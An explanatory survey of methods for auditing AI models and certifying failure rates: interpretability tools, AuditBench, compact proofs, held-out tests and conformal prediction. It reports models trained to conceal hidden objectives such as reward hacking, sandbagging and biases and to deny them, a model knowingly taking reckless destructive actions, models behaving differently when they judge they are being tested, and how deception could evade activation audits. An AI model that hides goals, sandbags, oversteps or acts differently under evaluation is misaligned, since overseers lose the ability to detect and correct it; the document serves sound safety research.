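Auditors study a model's weights, the numbers that stay the same for every input, and its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a particular text. They sometimes examine the training data too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a review of training data in its alignment chapter.

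Raw activations are unreadable, so auditors use tools to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for the next word. This shows which words score highest at that point. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Auditors can also change the activations while the model is answering. For instance, they can take the difference between its activations on honest and dishonest responses, called a steering vector, and add it to push the model towards honesty.

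In one case from *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. An AI agent acting as the auditor ran a sparse autoencoder on the model and saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It then questioned the model about AI policy until a bias against regulation became clear, and reported that bias.

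The clue came from the model's internals, and asking the model ordinary questions confirmed it. Anyone can check a positive finding this way, just as anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network, but a report that the model has no such bias can't be checked like that.

### Understanding a part and ruling something out everywhere

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency is the ability to tell what a particular piece of a model does, such as an attention head (a component that controls which earlier words the model draws on). Worst-case transparency is the ability to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. This requires covering every part of the model, whereas "worst-case" in network verification means covering every input in a region.

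Most interpretability work has studied easy parts of a model, which is enough for best-case transparency. Safety mostly requires worst-case transparency, because a developer needs to know that no part of the model is dangerous, and a thorough explanation of one harmless part is little evidence about the rest. Even if researchers understood most of the parts, a dangerous behaviour could come from the remainder or from how the understood parts interact.

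Hubinger says one way to get from understanding parts of a model to understanding the whole is to explain every piece and then check the property directly, but he expects other ways to be easier. He also recommends auditing games, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group has to find it. The second group can't choose an easy piece to explain, because the problem could be anywhere.

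### Planted objectives

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the model's designers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model with auditing tools, without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In a later game, Taylor, Black and colleagues planted sandbagging, which is deliberately poor performance on tests. Prompting those models without seeing their internals was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

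Games like these show that auditors can succeed, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. People also can't play again once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56.

Sheshadri and colleagues made these models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

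At that stage many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using supervised fine-tuning for half and KTO for the other half. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate answers with the confession edited out, while KTO also penalised the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions give 56 models.

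The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times per model, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

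| What the agent had besides chat | Does it use internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent itself | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
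| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without examining the model's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. All three take the model out of its usual role, in which it had learned to keep the secret. They helped only when another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to operate text completion itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

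User sampling, in which a model writes the user's messages, uncovered the favouritism towards Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated people from different AI laboratories. None of the tools that read internals helped uncover this behaviour.

The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models in which Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents and suppressed confessions by supervised fine-tuning. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone, but automatic text completion found it in 15. On models trained with KTO to suppress confessions, the tools that use internals lowered the average by between three and four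 percentage points.

One reason is that the agent still has to work out what a clue means. When it investigated a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those. A more capable investigator might use the same clues better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the gap to close as agents improve.

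Different tools also help find different behaviors. With Petri's results, the agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. An audit that uses several tools independently may therefore find more than one that uses only the best tool.

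The success rates measure only how often the agent found a problem that was there. Every model had something to find, and wrong guesses were not penalized as long as one of the ten was right. AuditBench therefore does not show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

Another approach is to make the model more willing to answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. They gave both the original and fine-tuned models hidden objectives, such as secretly sharing a user's location, with instructions to keep them confidential. The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. However, the objectives were in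 the model's instructions, so the experiment does not show that the method would expose a goal acquired in training. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the confession comes from a modified copy rather than the model the developer plans to release.

### How the making of test models affects the results

AuditBench's success rates depend heavily on the models' training method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and with supervised suppression of confessions, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and with KTO. On the KTO models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Automatic text completion reached 86.6% on the document-trained models, probably in part because they had learned their behaviour from plain documents and continuing plain text draws out such material.

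Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, take this objection further. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Researchers usually confirm that the model has the fault but seldom check what else the training changed. Wang and colleagues propose also comparing it with the original model to see whether it still knows as much and converses as well, and whether its reasoning and activations still look normal.

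Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. In conversation, these models scored 85.7% as well as the original model. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original. Some had learned to answer with only "yes" or "no", even when an auditor asked for an explanation. Wang and colleagues then trained new versions with the same rules by a gentler method, DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The new versions were much closer to the original, and the more a model's abilities recovered, the better an auditor using the logit lens could work out its rule.

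A second collection, of 19 models with harmless quirks, showed the same pattern. The logit lens revealed more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models can therefore make the logit lens look worse than it is.

Planted behaviour can also be too easy to find. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces. The published success rates could therefore be too high or too low, so nobody can correct them by simply raising or lowering them.

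Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model. If W₀ is the original's list of weights and W₁ the fine-tuned model's, the result is

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where a smaller q makes the model more normal but weakens the planted behaviour. They used these methods to build models with a more realistic fault, a bias in medical reasoning, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Here too, auditors' success varied with how normal the model was.

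The evidence has limits. The models in the two older collections have only one to two billion weights, and of the nine tools tried on the 80 models, only the logit lens showed a clear relationship. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that measured only the planted behaviour, although AuditBench's appendix describes checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to the models' ability to follow instructions.

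### Internal evidence in system cards

Examining a model's internals can help explain behaviour that has already been observed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Judging by the actions alone, these could have been honest mistakes, but Anthropic's analyses of the internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a model that doesn't recognise a forbidden action needs better judgement, while one that recognises it and goes ahead needs different priorities.

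The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 applied a similar method to whole sets of test conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked the state to a specific choice the model made. By this measure, in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence its actions, which affects how far the rest of the assessment can be trusted. The scores are weaker evidence than a count of actions, because they are judgements about readouts that may be wrong.

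Anthropic bases its overall conclusion on more than the audit. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it considers it "very unlikely" that the models covered have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and again "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment of the models themselves. The other two grounds are deliberately adversarial training experiments and knowledge of the processes that produced these models, and on these it judges the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". So Anthropic gives at least as much weight to examining the finished model as to its knowledge of the training, but relies on neither alone.

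In September, in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the estimated risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything auditors had seen in the model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk was still low for the next version.

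### Turning an explanation into a proof

A precise enough explanation of how a model works can shorten a proof about the model, as well as guide an auditor's questions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single attention layer. They set out to prove a lower bound on average accuracy over all possible lists.

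There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, such lists, so a computer can try them all. This counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, and they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry out the proof.

They began by working out how one of the models finds the largest number. Its attention layer gives each number in the list a share of attention, and a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number that is 1 smaller. In the list 5, 20, 22, 21, the 22 gets roughly 73% of the attention, the 21 gets 21%, the 20 gets 6%, and the 5 almost none. The layer then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so 22 gets the highest score, and the order of the list has little effect.

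With this explanation, a proof can skip most of the lists. Because attention takes a weighted average, the model must be right about 5, 20, 22, 21 if it is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. These simpler lists have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, like 5, 5, 22, 21 and 20, 20, 22, 21. A proof that checks only simple lists needs about four million times less calculation than checking every list.

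To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues bounded parts of the model separately and assumed the worst case for whatever they had not explained. The results below are averages over 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction for what they share | 2 million | 70.2% |
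| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same models, which are right 99.9% of the time, but the shorter proofs establish less. For comparison, a program that always answered "63" would be right on about 6% of lists.

The correction in the third row matters because two parts of the calculation can depend on the same number. Bounding them separately allows that number to have different values in the two parts, which can't happen. Interval bounds were loose for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for the same reason. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts hardly vary, so they rewrote the sum to remove most of this slack. That doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

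The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. Each proof consists of a procedure C, which calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that

for every model M of this design, C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M.

People prove the argument once, and a computer then runs C on each new model. Leroy's theorem about a verified compiler validator has the same division of work. If a model worked differently from the one the researchers had studied, C would return a number that was low but still correct.

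This is why the proof strategies could carry over to other training runs. Gross and colleagues explained one model in detail, then ran all 102 of their strategies on 151 models trained with different random seeds. Between models, the bound from the simple lists had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, and the bound from the shorter proof with the correction had one of 3.3 points. They also tested the method on another 604 models that handle lists of other lengths. Training evidently produced much the same solution each time, but the bounds don't depend on that.

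The bound also tests the explanation. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the numbers, which is nearly but not exactly true. At the same length, such a proof could establish higher accuracy for models that fit this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations obtained by other means, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

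### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to longer calculations is the part of a model that looks like noise. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. One pattern in the table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, and leaving out everything else changes the table very little. Calculating the full table takes time, so they simplified the matrices one at a time. Each simplification left a small error, and they had to assume that these errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

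Networks with many layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general formula. Let ε(l) be the largest possible error after layer l, K(l) the most by which that layer can magnify an error it receives, and δ(l) the new error from simplifying the layer itself. Then

ε(l) ≤ K(l) × ε(l − 1) + δ(l).

If every layer can double an incoming error and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer. In practice errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if someone can show why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would be easier to make but would no longer give a guarantee.

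Later work has improved the explanations more than it has increased the size of the models. Wu and colleagues studied small networks that carry out operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. All these proofs required people to analyse each kind of model by hand.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to automate that step with a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and describes many layers with a single set of features. The paper sets out a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof and applies part of it to a model that writes short stories. This model has 33 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the models that pick the largest number. The bounds are informative within some individual layers but vacuous for the model as a whole.

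The bounds are loose mainly because the proof treats each neuron as responding to one feature at a time and counts everything else as error. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per neuron raised this to 80%, but also increased its error in reconstructing the model's activations by 20%. This training loses information the model uses, and even an ordinary crosscoder captures less and less in deeper layers. It preserved more than 90% of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

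*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* has a more modest aim. Researchers usually observe a mechanism on one text at a time, and the method tries to establish that the observation holds under every small change to that text's internal representation. For example, it might establish that the model continues to attend most to the same words. This would make an auditor's finding more dependable for inputs close to the one examined, but it would not show that the same mechanism operates on other texts or that nothing else in the model matters.

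### When the search finds nothing

For large models, an audit is therefore still a search, and the value of a clean result depends on how often the search misses something. Researchers can measure how often audits miss faults in AuditBench because its designers know which faults they planted. Nobody has a list of the faults in an ordinarily trained model, so the ones an audit misses can't be counted. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and audit success rates vary widely between those methods.

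A developer could plant a fault in a copy of the new model and see whether the auditors find it. This would expose an audit too weak to find a known problem in that model. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, for the reasons Wang and colleagues give, so the test would not measure the miss rate the developer needs.

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* also considers a model that behaves well because it understands that it is in training. If such a model knew that auditors might examine its activations, it could make deception harder to detect by rarely thinking about it. If a developer found signs of deception and changed the training until the signs disappeared, the model might have stopped being deceptive, or its deception might have become undetectable.

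*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can't be found efficiently even by someone with all the weights. So no practical audit is guaranteed to find every hidden behaviour in every possible model.

The usual reply is that this result is about a malicious trainer who hides something on purpose. In ordinary training nobody is trying to hide anything, and Hubinger points out that an audit only has to work on the kinds of models normal training produces. That is a good reply for a developer who trains its own models and trusts its staff, although it doesn't establish that whatever ordinary training produces will be easy to find. It doesn't help a customer who receives a model from a supplier it does not trust. For that customer, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest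 returning to the training procedure and having the supplier prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, including the random choices. This requires far more computation than the training alone, and it works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure in advance.

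## What do held-out tests and conformal prediction certify?

Testers can calculate how likely a bad model is to pass a held-out test, whereas nobody knows how often an interpretability audit misses a fault. The calculation requires a fixed model, a definition of failure, and cases drawn independently from the distribution the model will meet in use. The cases must have played no part in producing or choosing the model, so reusing one test set for many models makes the calculation invalid.

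### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any model with a higher failure rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. After n cases without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

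Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. The exact formula requires 2,995 clean cases for a limit of 0.1%, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents.

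The 95% means that at most one in twenty of the models that exceed the limit will pass the test. A model that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good. For example, if a developer builds only unfit models, every model that passes will be unfit.

A test can also allow for some failures. One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so a model with one failure in 3,000 cases has a certified failure rate of at most 0.16%. The tester has to choose the number of cases beforehand, since someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will pass more bad models than the formula allows.

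The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or training. The simple learning-theory bound on the error rate of a network with a billion weights was 7,400%, while 3,000 test cases without an error give a bound of 0.1% for a network of any size. The tester doesn't need to understand the training procedure or trust the people who ran it, provided those people never had access to the test cases.

A test result applies only to the mix of cases tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system in which language models turn plain descriptions into SysMLv2, a language for specifying engineered systems, and try again when a checker reports errors. All 604 cases ended without errors, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But the cases were spread over four models, and this limit is for that mixture. If each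 model had a quarter of the cases, the limit for any single model would be about 2%.

The independence of the test cases matters as much as their number. Suppose a tester checks 3,000 fields on 100 invoices and finds no mistakes. If mistakes tend to affect a whole invoice, because the scan is poor or the layout unusual, the evidence is closer to 100 cases than to 3,000, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

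### The cost of certifying rare failures

The number of test cases needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The following table assumes 95% confidence and no failures in the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Failures per day at this rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 10 |
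| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 0.01 |

A developer who has tested 3 million cases without a failure may still face ten failures a day. The last row corresponds to aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A direct test would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Raising the confidence level requires comparatively few extra cases. Going from 95% to 99% confidence in a limit of 0.1% raises the number of cases from 2,995 to 4,603. Testing several properties at once also adds comparatively few cases per property, because it only requires higher confidence in each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists seven requirements for a document reader, including exact amounts, exact identifiers and the right currency, and suggests dividing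 the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With equal shares, about 4,940 error-free cases per requirement would support a 0.1% limit on each, with 95% confidence that all seven limits hold.

Testers can sometimes assess much rarer events by dividing them into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources. Complete successes, the unwanted events here, are rare, so testers start the agent at each of several milestones and see whether it reaches the next.

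Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. An agent with the same chance p of passing each milestone would fail all forty attempts with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 8.8%. Its chance of passing all four milestones would then be 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%, and unequal chances would make this smaller. Testing the whole task would take about 61,000 failed attempts, instead of forty, to establish the same limit at the same confidence.

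The saving depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check. In real use, the agent's chance of passing each milestone must be no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both when a hidden condition is present and neither when it is absent. If the condition is present in 10% of campaigns, testing each milestone separately on fresh campaigns gives a 10% success rate for each. Multiplying the two rates suggests a 1% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10%.

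The limit also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

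Measuring a failure rate requires judging whether each answer is a failure. For a road sign, comparing the answer with the correct label is enough. For a language model's reply, the definition of failure can change the result considerably. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts harmful replies, the next also counts replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries, so the difference in expected failures between definitions grows with the number of queries.

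A judge that overlooks failures weakens the limit. If it misses half of them at random, the limit on the true failure rate doubles, and if it misses nine in ten, 3,000 clean cases support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, more cases won't reveal it. The SysMLv2 checker, for instance, tests whether the output conforms to the language, so it would pass a valid specification of the wrong machine.

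False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a judge wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, a model that never fails has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a flag. People can review the flagged replies and clear the model, but they can't read the 3 million replies needed for a claim of one in a million. An automatic judge has to read most of them, and someone has to measure how many failures it misses. That measurement requires many real failures, which are scarce for the models that need such a demanding test. Current judges are also far from this standard. Among the safety judges that Lamb and colleagues certified, the lowest guaranteed error rate was 16.9%.

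### Split conformal prediction

A held-out test measures how often a model's answers are wrong. In conformal prediction, the developer chooses the error rate first, and the system gives as many possible answers as it needs to stay within that rate. The usual version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets it out in general form.

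Conformal prediction requires a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a network that recognises 40 kinds of road sign, the score could be 1 minus the probability the network gives to y. The following procedure uses 99 labelled photographs and a target error of 10%.

1. Set aside the 99 photographs for calibration, so that they play no part in training the network or choosing the score.
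2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each photograph.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least 15%. A clear photograph might produce the set {stop}, and a blurred one {stop, no entry}.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. If the new photograph and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable, and no scores tie, the score of the new photograph's correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the correct label when this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability is therefore 90/100, and ties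 can only raise it.

For n calibration cases and a target error α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With eight cases and a 10% target, that position is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the procedure has to return every label. A useful set requires at least nine cases at a 10% target and at least 999 at 0.1%.

The proof uses only ranks, so it holds for any model, any score and any number of calibration cases. The guarantee can fail if the cases are not exchangeable, for instance if the inputs change after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested the method on eight small language models with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When the settings were the same in calibration and use, coverage averaged 90.2% against a target of 90%.

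### One calibration set may be unlucky

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases, but a developer usually calibrates only once. If the 99 photographs happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low, and the prediction sets made with it will contain the correct answer less than 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage.

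Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage from one calibration set when the cases are independent and there are no ties. With 99 calibration scores and a 10% target error rate, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 percentage point.

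A developer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, coverage is at least 90% for 97.5% of calibration sets.

The most cautious threshold is the largest calibration score. The prediction set for every calibration case then contains the right answer, and the probability that the coverage is below 1 − p is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a test with no failures. The zero-failure bound is thus a special case of conformal prediction, in which a "failure" is a prediction set without the right answer. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage is at least 97% with 95% confidence.

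### A guarantee for the sets

Conformal prediction certifies the model, score and threshold as a whole system, and a useless model gets the same guarantee as a good one. If a network gives all 40 road signs the same probability, every score is 0.975 and every prediction set contains all 40 labels, so coverage is 100% but a driver learns nothing from the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when a model fits the data badly, the sets may even be infinite.

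The size of the sets therefore indicates how good the model is, and a developer can measure it on further held-out cases. A car that needs a single answer could use the network when the set contains one label and slow down otherwise, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those single answers alone. Suppose half the photographs produce a set with one label, and all the errors occur in that half. The overall error rate is 10%, but the answers the car acts on are wrong 20% of the time.

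Errors can also concentrate in one part of the population. Coverage of 100% on four fifths of cases and 50% on the rest averages 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

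If the groups are known in advance, the developer can calibrate each of them separately. The doctor would take one threshold from the scores of patients under 25 and another from those of older patients, and the rank argument would then hold within each group. This requires more data. To have 99 calibration cases in each of 20 groups, the developer needs 1,980 cases, and many more if some groups are rare.

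### Why there is no such guarantee for each individual

When the inputs vary continuously, shrinking the groups until every patient has their own guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. The proof resembles the one about the saboteur's training example, which shows that black-box tests of training procedures are limited.

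Let x be an input, such as one exact combination of age, weight and blood values, and let y be any outcome, however absurd. Suppose another world differs from the real one only in that, with some tiny probability, a patient has exactly the values x and the outcome y. In that world, a patient with the values x almost certainly has the outcome y, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every patient must include y in its range for x at least 90% of the time. But the doctor's data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method must include y just as often in the real world. This holds for every y, so the range for x must contain each conceivable outcome about 90% of the time.

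The result applies even when the real data are well behaved, because the guarantee must also hold when they are not. If the doctor assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, some methods approach individual coverage as the data grow.

Barber and colleagues asked whether any method could achieve a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, including subgroups nobody has thought of. A crude method is to make the doctor's ranges wide enough to cover 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors then fall within one subgroup of 10%, the error rate there is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the guarantee requires ranges this wide, even though much narrower ones would usually give 95% coverage.

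Useful guarantees become possible again if the family of subgroups is simple enough for the amount of data. The subgroups might be age bands or, if the doctor records few enough measurements, groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. Other methods relax the goal differently. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes one by Hore and Barber that builds the prediction set for a slightly shifted copy of the input.

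A developer can therefore certify coverage for groups that someone has named and for which there are data. For any other group, only the overall average is certified. Overall coverage can be 90% even if the predictions fail on every case in a group that makes up 1% of the total.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Some errors are a matter of degree. A network that outlines tumours on scans can miss a few pixels or a whole tumour, and a developer may want to limit the average fraction missed. Conformal risk control limits this average, and Angelopoulos and colleagues treat it as an extension of the same reasoning.

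Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, here by drawing larger outlines, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the fraction of the tumour missed on scan i. This loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with λ. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the new scan, for which the developer assumes the worst possible loss. With 99 scans and a target of 10%, the losses can total at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses, which gives the same threshold as the 90th smallest score.

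To see why it works, suppose the developer also knew the new scan's loss and chose the smallest λ for which the average loss over all 100 scans was at most 10%. By exchangeability, the new scan is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss would be at most 10%. The λ actually chosen is at least as cautious, because the developer assumed a loss of 1 when the true loss may be smaller.

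The argument fails if more caution can increase the loss. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the developer wants to limit the error rate among its answers. Raising the threshold may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, which would increase the error rate. Learn Then Test handles such cases by using the calibration data to test, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the target. The developer accepts only the thresholds for which this hypothesis is rejected. The tests must be strict enough that the chance of accepting even one bad threshold is small.

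With 50 candidate thresholds, a total error probability of 5% can be split evenly, giving each test 0.1%. If a threshold passes only when the tester sees no failures, certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% then takes 6,905 answers per threshold instead of 2,995. The developer can use any threshold that passes. Alternatively, the developer can test the thresholds in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fails, and each test can use the full 5%.

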